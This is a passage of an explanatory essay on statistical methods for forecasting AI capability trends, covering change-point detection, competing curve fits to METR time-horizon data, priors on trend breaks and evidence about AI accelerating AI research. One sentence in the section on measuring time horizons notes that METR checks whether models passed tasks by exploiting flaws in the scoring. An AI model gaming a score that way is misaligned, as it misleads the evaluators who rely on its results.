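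1. Move a small share of the probability to the possibility that a new pace has just begun. The example uses 5% a quarter, which means a change every five years on average.
2. Multiply the probability of each possibility by how well it predicted the new gain. If the old pace continues, the prediction is 4 points, give or take 2. If a new pace has just begun, the method doesn't know what it is, so the prediction is much vaguer. The example assumes that new paces are centred on 4 points a quarter with a standard deviation of 4. If a new pace began earlier, the prediction uses the gains since then.
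3. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

In the fourth quarter, the gain of 7 is slightly more probable under the vague prediction than under the old pace, so the probability of a change rises a little. In the fifth quarter, a gain of 9 would be very unusual at the old pace. It is about ten times as probable if a new pace began in the fourth quarter, because the prediction is then based partly on the gain of 7. By the end, the method gives a 47% probability that the new pace began in the fourth quarter and 21% that it began in the fifth. If it began in the fourth, the estimated pace is 7.7 points a quarter.

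This probability is easier to use than an alarm, but it depends on how often we assume changes happen. If we expect a change in 1% of quarters instead of 5%, the probability drops from 88% to just under 60%. CUSUM doesn't require that assumption, but a forecaster makes a similar judgement when choosing its threshold.

### Why slowdowns take longer to see

Halving the quarterly gain is harder to detect than doubling it because a halving changes the gain by fewer points, even though the two are equal as ratios. In the invented index, a doubling adds 4 points to the quarterly gain, while a halving removes only 2. With noise of 2 points and one false alarm per 100 quarters, CUSUM takes about six quarters to detect a halving and just over two to detect a doubling.

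The difference is larger in a series that contains only records. An acceleration quickly adds high points to the series, while a slowdown shows up only as a longer wait for the next record. A lucky record makes that wait even longer. If the latest record is 2 points too high, models improving at 14 points a year take less than two months to catch up with it, while models improving at 7 points a year take almost three and a half.

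Forecasters can recover some of the missing evidence by counting the time since the last record. Suppose records arrive at random, every 7 weeks on average if the trend continues and every 14 weeks if the pace has halved. After T weeks without a record, the Bayes factor for a slowdown is:

Bayes factor = e^(T/7 − T/14) = e^(T/14)

Without a new record, the Bayes factor for a slowdown takes about 15 weeks to reach 3 and 32 weeks to reach 10. Each new record halves the factor, because records are half as frequent if progress has slowed.

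The summer of 2026 shows how such evidence can mislead. Claude Fable 5 set the ECI record on 9 June, and no model beat it for 12 weeks. By the end of August, the Bayes factor for a slowdown was about 2.4, enough to raise a 10% probability of a slowdown to 21%. Then Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both beat the record in the first three days of September. Their timing alone cut the factor to about 0.6, which is evidence against a slowdown.

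Releases come in clusters, so a real gap is weaker evidence than this formula implies. Models that fail to set a record can provide additional data during the gap. Anthropic's slope ratio would have stayed at 1.86 to 4.3 however many weaker models followed Claude Mythos Preview, even if the company's progress had stopped. Forecasters watching for a slowdown should also follow a series that includes every company's main releases, with separate lines for models of different sizes.

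## When several curves fit the past equally well

Someone who knows the current pace of progress still has to decide which curve to extend. In early 2026, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzed METR's results by fitting four curves to them. The curves nearly matched over the past, but their dates for reaching a one-month time horizon differed by up to ten months, and one curve almost never reached that horizon.

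### Four curves through the same results

The reanalysis uses the same IRT formula as the ECI, but applies it to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks:

probability of success = σ(s × (A − D))

A is the model's ability, and D and s are the task's difficulty and slope. (METR instead gives each model its own slope.) Difficulty depends on t, the time the task takes a person:

D = c + k × log t + e

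The last term, e, lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for a model as an average task 4.7 times as long, so an unusually hard ten-minute task can be as difficult as an ordinary 47-minute one.

Ability follows a curve over time, but each model can be somewhat better or worse than it predicts. Because difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, a straight line in ability means the time horizon grows exponentially, here doubling every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). The other three curves are a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve that levels off. The table shows when each curve reaches two thresholds at 50% success.

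| Curve | Parameters | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

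The second threshold comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has used it for an AI that could automate coding. The gap between the linear and quadratic dates grows from ten months at the first threshold to 31 months at the second. The intervals are also too narrow, because the reanalysis treats the human times as exactly known.

The power law allowed for a downward bend, but the fit gave no support for one. The saturating curve still fits about as well as the others, so a later slowdown remains possible.

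The reanalysis compares the curves with a leave-one-out score, which sums the log probability of each result under a model fitted to all the others. The four totals differ by at most about 6 points, which is too little to separate the curves, according to the reanalysis. A log Bayes factor of 6 would mean odds of about 400 to 1, but this score is not a Bayes factor. It also probably couldn't have identified the best forecaster. If we hide GPT-5's result on one task, its results on all the other tasks still determine its ability almost completely, whichever curve we use, so the four curves make nearly the same prediction. A harder test would be to hide every result from the newest models and predict those, as Epoch AI did in its comparison of eight curves.

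A METR researcher suggested that older models, going back to GPT-2, might separate the curves better. With those models added, the curves' scores differed by only about 3 points. The older models also introduced a kink that no single smooth curve fits well, and the reanalysis didn't include a line with a bend.

### A singularity that the data can't date

The author also fitted a curve that reaches infinite ability on a particular date. The posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior, so the data added practically nothing to the author's starting assumption.

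On a logarithmic scale, a hyperbolic curve is nearly straight until the singularity is close. Suppose the time horizon has doubled every 4.3 months, on average, for two years, and is on a hyperbolic path to a singularity five years from now. A straight line through the logarithms would still match every time horizon in those two years to within about 18%. If the singularity were ten years away, the line would match to within about 9%. METR's estimates have typically been uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, so the data would look almost the same under either date, and the Bayes factor between them is close to 1.

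This matters because there is a reasonable argument for a curve of this type. One of the main researchers behind the original time-horizon study writes in a note for METR that an artificial general intelligence should have an infinite time horizon, so growth should eventually become faster than exponential. The researcher also warns that the AI Futures Project's forecast depends heavily on how much faster. Changing that assumption alone can move the forecast date for automated coding anywhere from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for choosing the right value.

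### Averaging over the curves

A forecaster who can't choose between curves doesn't have to. Bayesian model averaging combines their forecasts, weighting each curve by its posterior probability:

P(date) = sum over curves of P(curve given the data) × P(date given the curve and the data)

Each curve's weight is proportional to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood. If the curves explain the data equally well, the weights stay at their prior values.

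With equal weights on the three curves that keep rising, the average date for a one-month horizon is March 2028. If we approximate each forecast with a bell curve matched to its published interval, the combined 95% interval runs from about April 2027 to March 2029. That is about two years, compared with 14 to 20 months for the individual curves. Nearly half the variance comes from disagreement between the curves, which a forecaster using only one curve would miss.

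The saturating curve makes an average date meaningless, because it almost never reaches the threshold. It is better to ask for the probability of reaching it by a certain time:

| Weights (linear / quadratic / power law / saturating) | Average date, if reached | Probability by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 33% / 33% / 33% / 0% | March 2028 | 92% |
| 80% / 10% / 10% / 0% | July 2028 | 84% |
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | March 2028 | 69% |

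The first and last rows have the same average date, but in the last row AI has roughly a one-in-four chance of never getting there. The saturating curve's weight matters more here than the choice among the other three. Averaging also covers only the listed curves, so none of these weights allows for a straight line that bends in 2027.

### A typical task and a random task

The reanalysis distinguishes between two 80% time horizons. The typical horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The random-task horizon, which the reanalysis calls marginal, is the length at which the model has an 80% chance of completing a task picked at random from those of that length.

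The two differ because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy tasks raise it. Suppose tasks of some length are divided equally into easy, average and hard. A model with an 80% chance on the average ones might have a 97% chance on the easy ones and 31% on the hard ones, so its success rate on a random task is only 69%. It reaches 80% on random tasks only at a shorter length, where it solves the average task about 90% of the time. At 50% the difference disappears, because chances of 90%, 50% and 10% still average 50%.

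Tasks of the same length do differ this much in practice. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If only task length mattered, that figure would be about 60%.

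The reanalysis estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes but a random-task horizon of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes. The author interpreted METR's figures as typical horizons and therefore called them about ten times too long.

METR's researchers agreed that the random-task horizon is the useful one, but argued that their method already comes close to it. METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, including the unusually hard ones, so the variation in difficulty makes the curve shallower and lowers the 80% horizon. The author accepted that it was wrong to describe METR's figures as typical horizons, but still argued that they aren't quite random-task horizons either.

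A statistician who works with METR raised a second objection, that the reanalysis treats estimated human times the same as measured ones. If a task listed as one hour really takes people four, it will look unusually hard for its length because the listed time is wrong. The statistician's own Bayesian model handled the two kinds of times separately and gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models.

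In March 2026, METR found that 80% of its estimated task lengths were within about a factor of four of the true length. By a rough calculation, errors of that size would account for nearly half the variance in difficulty that the reanalysis found among tasks with estimated lengths. Without those errors, one standard deviation of difficulty among these tasks would correspond to a factor of about 3 in length instead of 4.7. The tenfold correction is therefore probably too large, though some gap would remain.

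Even the full correction, from 21 minutes to 0.8, delays the forecast dates for a one-month horizon at 80% success by only 11 to 20 months. The correction removes 4.7 doublings, or about 20 months at 4.3 months each, so the linear curve's date moves from February 2029 to October 2030. The quadratic date moves by 11 months and the power-law date by 14, because growth on those curves is faster by then.

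### Checking the curves against November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's first results on a new set of harder tasks. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and time horizons doubled about every 3.6 months.

METR counts a month as 167 working hours. Growing from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 doublings, which at 3.6 months each would finish in September 2027. That is six months before the linear curve's 95% interval begins, so it looks like strong evidence that growth is faster than exponential.

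But judging by its own figures, the reanalysis seems to use a calendar month, which has about 730 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a random-task horizon of 0.8 minutes, and the linear curve reaches one month in October 2030. At 4.3 months per doubling, the horizon would double almost 16 times in that period, to about 760 hours. It would reach a working month in early 2030.

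If a month means a calendar month of 730 hours, METR's new pace gives a date of around April 2028, within the intervals of all three rising curves. If we instead convert the forecast to a month of 167 hours, the linear curve reaches that length in December 2027, about nine months before it reaches 730 hours. The interval runs from about June 2027 to August 2028, so September 2027 is early but unsurprising.

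The level of the latest result doesn't separate the curves either. Running the linear curve back from September 2028 gives about 21 hours for November 2026. A quadratic that passes through its own published dates and matches the linear curve in late 2025 gives about 40 hours. The measured 27 hours falls between these predictions, which are less than one doubling apart.

The doubling time of 3.6 months is just below the linear curve's interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. This would be modest evidence of acceleration if METR had not changed its tasks. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell by 21% with the same models. The drop from 4.3 to 3.6 months is only 16%, so new tasks could produce it without any change in the rate of progress.

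The endpoints also suggest a slower pace. The time horizon grew from just under an hour in February 2025 to 27 hours in autumn 2026, which is 4.8 doublings in about 18 to 21 months, or one every 3.8 to 4.3 months. This comparison, too, mixes old and new tasks, and a fair one would need the older models' time horizons on the new tasks.

### Why time horizons are getting harder to measure

METR needed new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the best models. By May 2026, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The old set had no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so it couldn't show where those models would start to fail consistently.

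Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate because each human attempt at a 30-hour task takes a skilled professional most of a working week, and many attempts fail. Running the AI models is easier but still takes METR at least one to two weeks per model. METR runs each model on each task six times, then checks whether the model ran out of its token budget or passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Human reviewers examine the suspicious runs.

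The listed lengths of the longest tasks are probably too high on average, because tasks with overestimated lengths are more likely to end up at the top of the range. As a simple test, METR capped every length at eight hours. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by only 10 to 15%, so large overestimates of the longest tasks were not the main reason for the high scores.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested errors in the human times more broadly. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

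Misjudging every task's length by the same factor doesn't change the measured doubling time, but misjudging longer tasks by a larger factor does. Suppose METR gave its longest tasks to its fastest people, so that an ordinary professional would need 32 hours for a task listed as 16, while the one-hour tasks are listed correctly. A model series that seems to go from one hour to 16 has actually gone from one hour to 32, which is five doublings instead of four, so a measured doubling time of 4 months should be 3.2. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR. If the lengths of the longest tasks were overestimated instead, growth would look faster than it is.

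The relationship between human time and difficulty may also change with task length. The reanalysis assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let the relationship curve, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with a much smaller gain in ability than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curved version predicted results on left-out tasks better than a straight-line version on all 12 of their measures, and the improvement was largest for models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

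If there is another flat stretch above 30 hours, time horizons could jump to a month while ability rises at its usual pace. A steep stretch would make progress seem to stall. All four curves in the reanalysis extend the straight-line relationship into this range, so their intervals leave out a source of error that could be larger than the disagreement between the curves.

METR's update also includes tasks without a simple right answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tasks are valuable because research depends on judgement, but they are harder to put on the time-horizon scale, since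 someone has to decide what counts as success.

### What more results would settle

Another year of results could show whether the linear or the quadratic curve fits better. For November 2027, the quadratic predicts a time horizon of about 730 hours and the linear curve about 145, a fivefold difference that is well outside METR's usual error. But to measure time horizons that long, METR would need tasks that take a person weeks or months. METR notes that its older tasks were all self-contained, while most jobs of that length involve working with other people. It is unclear whether an AI with such a time horizon should be able to do the whole job alone or only with regular feedback from a manager, and the two interpretations could give quite different trends.

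Further results would be less useful for testing the saturating curve. They can rule out any ceiling that models have already passed, but not a higher one. A distant singularity is just as hard to rule out. If the time horizon is still doubling about every four months at the end of 2027, a forecaster can reject a singularity in 2028 but not one in 2035.

METR would need more tasks with measured human times to settle the dispute over 80% horizons. Testing more models on the existing tasks would help much less. Horizons at higher success rates are even harder to measure. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks. If mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could reach 99% at any length, so every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

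Testing models on more software tasks also can't show whether their time horizons carry over to other work. METR found that time horizons for using a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates, extrapolated from ECI scores, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

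A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by about 22 months, at 4.3 months per doubling. More seriously, Naam found that OpenAI's internal time horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted. Four months is too short to establish a different trend, but if the gap keeps growing, even a correct curve for METR's tasks will give dates for real research work that are too early by a growing margin.

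## Where the prior comes from

The conclusion a forecaster should draw from Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 depends heavily on the prior, which can't be derived from the score itself. The forecaster can base the prior on how often such trends have broken before and on what drives them.

### One break in four years

The ECI records from December 2021 to November 2025 contain one widely accepted break, the near-doubling of pace that Epoch AI dates to April 2024. METR's time horizon also sped up in 2024, but that is probably the same event seen on a second measure, so it shouldn't count twice. One break in four years is a rate of 0.25 a year. If breaks arrive at random at a steady rate r, then:

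chance of at least one break within T years = 1 − e^(−r × T)

At 0.25 breaks a year, the chance of a break in the next year is 22%. But we can infer very little about the rate from a single event, which we can see by comparing the probability of exactly one break in four years at different rates.

| Breaks per year | Probability of exactly one in four years | Chance of a break in the next year |
|---|---|---|
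| 0.05 | 16% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 37% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 39% |
| 1 | 7% | 63% |

A rate of one break every ten years fits the record as well as a rate of one every two years. A standard 90% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one break every 80 years to slightly more than one a year.

The rate also depends on which series we count. METR's data go back to 2019, so one break there means a rate of about 0.14 a year. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's scores on the AECI, the company's own version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Counting this as a second break would give two breaks in five years, or 0.4 a year. But a forecaster testing whether progress sped up in 2026 can't also put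 that speed-up into the prior.

For Claude Fable 5.2, the hypothesis was that the pace had doubled in the 67 days before its release. At 0.25 breaks a year, the chance of any break in that period is about 4.5%. If speeding up and slowing down are equally likely, the chance of a speed-up is just over 2%, well below the 10% in the earlier example. To justify 10%, a forecaster needs other evidence that multiplies the odds by about five. The only accepted break was upward, but one case isn't enough to predict the direction of the next, so most of that evidence has to be about what might have caused a speed-up.

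### Why progress might slow

The main argument for a slowdown concerns reinforcement learning, which companies expanded rapidly from a very small base. While it was a tiny part of the training budget, they could multiply it at almost no cost. Suppose the rest of a model's training costs 100 units:

| Cost of reinforcement learning | Total cost | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.1 | |
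| 1 | 101 | 1% |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

Each row represents the same tenfold increase, but the last ones are expensive. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that companies had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million, which nobody can afford.

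Once reinforcement learning takes up much of the training compute budget, the compute spent on it can grow only about as fast as the budget does. Training compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year, and even at the fourfold rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. If the speed-up of 2024 came from tenfold increases made while reinforcement learning was a small share of the budget, it should fade as such increases run out.

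Growth in the computing power used for training may slow as runs become more expensive. The price of computing power has historically fallen by about 30% a year, so if training runs use four times as much each year, each year's runs cost about 2.8 times as much as the last year's. At that rate, the cost of a run would grow from $1 billion today to about $170 billion in five years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect growth in both training compute and the number of human researchers to slow, which would make progress slower unless AI makes up the difference.

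This argument seems right about the direction but doesn't give a date. In early 2026, one forum writer predicted that growth in the time horizon would start to slow in 2026 or 2027 and then return to one doubling every seven months. In November 2026, METR still found a doubling every 3.6 months. That is evidence against a slowdown early in 2026, but only weak evidence against one in 2027. Even if growth slows, models will keep their earlier gains. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, time horizons are about ten times longer than if they had doubled every seven months.

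### Why progress might speed up

The argument for acceleration is that AI now does a growing share of AI research, so better models help produce the next ones faster. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 investigating this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

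Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the productivity of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but not on this assessment.)

1. Capability grows through more computing power and through better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
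2. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty about how much faster methods are improving, Cotra takes two to three times, which requires four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required amount of labour keeps growing. Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 is tenfold.

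The first two steps convert any estimate of researchers' productivity into a pace of progress. The table does this for two assumptions about how much of past progress came from better methods.

| Researcher productivity | Overall pace if methods supplied half of progress | Overall pace if methods supplied two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
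| 4 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 times | 2.2 times | 2.6 times |

Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times from internal models, which is consistent with a doubling even after some allowance for harder ideas. But such self-reports may be far too high. Kwa (2026) instead used Anthropic's figure that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the reasoning. A doubling would raise the overall pace by only 20 to 30%.

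METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. A forecaster therefore has to treat METR's conclusion as testimony, and ask how likely METR would have been to reach it if AI were contributing much less. The published estimates are also uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. One possible reason METR gives for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case some of the apparent speed-up did not occur.

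The 2024 break doesn't support this argument either. Models then were too weak at coding to help researchers much, so something else must have caused it.

### What each cause predicts

A trend can stay straight while both forces are at work, because they may cancel out. To find out which is operating, we have to look at where and when the trend changes.

| Cause | What we should see |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning gets expensive | Mathematics and coding slow first, at each company as this training takes up a large share of its budget |
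| Growth in computing power eases | Progress slows in every field, after growth in chips and training runs has visibly slowed |
| AI speeds up research | The slope keeps getting steeper, companies with the best internal models pull ahead, and models improve more for the same computing power |
| One unusually large training run | A jump, a more expensive model, and then the old slope |

A single high score fits both of the last two rows, and only later releases can tell them apart.

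### Evidence from outside benchmarks

In spring 2026, after the release of Claude Mythos Preview, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compared benchmark results with three other indicators.

The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Todd values revenue because it is hard to game. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth would have accelerated even if each company's growth rate had stayed the same. For example, if one company earns $90 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns $10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

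Todd thought the fourfold gain in researcher productivity that Anthropic's staff reported from Claude Mythos Preview was too high, partly because METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. He preferred Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 times. A gain of that size would raise the overall pace of progress by only about 20%, too little to explain the model's high score.

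**Compute prices.** If AI can do more valuable work, companies should be willing to pay more for the chips that run it. The price of renting chips had risen by 30% in four months, after years of decline. Todd wasn't sure whether the increase was the start of a trend or a temporary effect of popular coding products.

Todd concluded that an acceleration might have begun but that it was too early to tell. The most likely explanations seemed to be luck, with Anthropic catching up on benchmarks where it had lagged, or an unusually large training run. Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times larger. Todd also considered that models might be learning general skills for long tasks, which would make the acceleration last.

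Todd sensibly listed in advance what to watch, including whether the next one or two big releases would also be above the ECI trend. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above Epoch AI's September line, and Claude Fable 5 was about half a point above it. Both results are well within the usual scatter, and Epoch AI included both models when fitting the line, so they are at most slight evidence of acceleration.

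### When two indicators are one fact

Agreement between indicators is strong evidence only if they could have disagreed. Todd asked whether to trust an estimate that put Claude Mythos Preview on trend on the public ECI or Anthropic's index, which put it well above trend. A reader pointed out that the public estimate was Anthropic's figures converted to another scale. Todd's estimate of the model's time horizon also came from Anthropic's index, so all three figures relied on a single measurement.

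Indicators from different data can also overlap, so, as with successive scores, the Bayes factor for the second has to take the first into account. Suppose a high benchmark score favours acceleration by 2.5 to 1. Taken alone, fast revenue growth has a 60% chance if progress is accelerating and a 30% chance if it isn't, a factor of 2. Multiplying the two factors to get 5 would overstate the evidence, because a strong coding model can raise both the score and revenue, whether or not the long-run pace has changed. Given the high score, fast revenue growth might have an 80% chance under acceleration and a 70% chance otherwise. Its factor is then only 1.14, and the combined factor is about 2.9.

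Revenue and compute prices similarly overlap, because customers who pay for coding agents also add to demand for chips. A careful measurement of researchers' productivity is more independent, because it concerns a cause of progress and doesn't have to use benchmark scores. It would be less independent if researchers judged their own productivity partly by the new model's scores.

### Past reports of a slowdown

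Epoch AI's data show no slowdown in late 2024, when many people said that progress from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, was stalling. The October 2024 Claude model scored about a point above the trend for non-reasoning models. In December, o1 scored 142.7, more than eight points above that trend and 1.6 above the later trend line for reasoning models.

The narrower claim about pretraining is harder to judge. The very large GPT-4.5 was also above the trend for non-reasoning models. But the trend doesn't account for cost, so each extra dollar spent on pretraining could have been adding less even as scores kept rising. The mistake was to infer from trouble with one method that overall progress would slow, just as companies were finding another method.

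GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. It scored 24 points more than GPT-4, but only 2.5 more than o3-pro, which had come out two months earlier. When releases are this frequent, each model improves only a little on the last, even if progress is fast. Greenblatt concluded more carefully that large increases in reinforcement learning and several bigger training runs had not produced very large jumps, although progress was still somewhat faster than the historical rate.

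GPT-5's score is 150 by definition, very close to the 150.1 predicted by Epoch AI's September 2026 line. This match is weaker support for the trend than it seems, because Epoch AI fitted the line to GPT-5 itself and seven later records.

A fairer test uses only the five reasoning-model records before GPT-5. A line through them rises by 14.4 points a year and predicts 150.5 for GPT-5's release date, with a 90% interval from about 146.5 to 154.5. GPT-5 scored 150.0, so it was on trend by this test too. But if the pace had halved after o3-pro, the expected score would have been 149.3, and a score of 150.0 is about equally probable whether the pace halved or held steady. The score is therefore not good evidence of a slowdown, but it doesn't rule out a recent one. Nobody could have run this test when GPT-5 was released, because Epoch AI launched the index later.

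These cases, along with the failed prediction of a plateau on SWE-bench Verified, suggest that claims that AI has hit a wall are weak evidence of a slowdown. If commentators announce a wall in 80% of real slowdowns and 50% of ordinary periods, an announcement has a Bayes factor of only 1.6. The cases all come from one period of fast progress, and people remember them partly because the predictions failed, so they don't show that the next such claim will be wrong.

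### Forecasts that were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts and found that most were too low. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% a year before that date and 94% by September 2026.

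Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend of 2024 would continue or progress would return to the old trend, so he often forecast something halfway between. The faster trend continued. On the ECI, the old trend was 6 points a year and the faster one 14, so a halfway forecast would have been 10. A forecaster who thinks the two trends equally likely should use a prior that gives a probability to each, because progress may be unlikely to land in the middle.

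Todd also overlooked that percentage scores follow an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, so going from 2% to 4% can take about as long as going from 10% to 20%.

The misses are not fully independent, because a continuation of the fast trend can by itself make forecasts of mathematics scores, coding scores and revenue all too low. Some forecasts were also too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, made quantitative predictions for that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that actual progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

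The same group's forecasts show how quickly a prior can change. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast automated coding about a year and a half sooner than the group had before, partly because METR had revised its tasks and found a faster trend. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed the dates in August, before METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

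In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a probability of under 4% for a speed-up that large by November. They all now expect that, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI will probably be able to replace a company's whole staff of human researchers in 2027, even if those researchers are the best in the world.

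If a model gives an event a 4% probability and someone then reports that it happened, either the model or the report may be wrong. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. The Bayes factor is then 6, which raises a prior of 4% to only 20%. A forecaster who already distrusted the model and started at 15% would reach 51%. The group's main calculation instead keeps only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, which gives a median date of February 2027. That date assumes METR's estimate is right, so a forecaster still has to weigh how likely that is.

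Lifland and colleagues also made several simpler extrapolations, most of which give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. These extrapolations rely heavily on METR's assessment and on Anthropic's reports about its own work, so they are not independent confirmations. The group says its analysis of why the old model failed is preliminary.

### A run of successes

The trend could still break, even though many predictions of a slowdown have failed. If the ECI goes two more years without a break, the record will be one break in six years instead of one in four. That would lower the chance of a break in the following year only from 22% to 15%.

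Some new records that match the trend aren't evidence against a future slowdown. Suppose one forecaster thinks reinforcement learning will become too expensive to expand quickly in 2028, and another thinks this won't happen until 2035. Both expect the trend line to stay straight through 2027, so the Bayes factor between their views stays at 1 no matter how many records fall on the line before 2028. To choose between them, a forecaster would have to look at how much of each training budget goes to reinforcement learning and how much capability each further increase adds.
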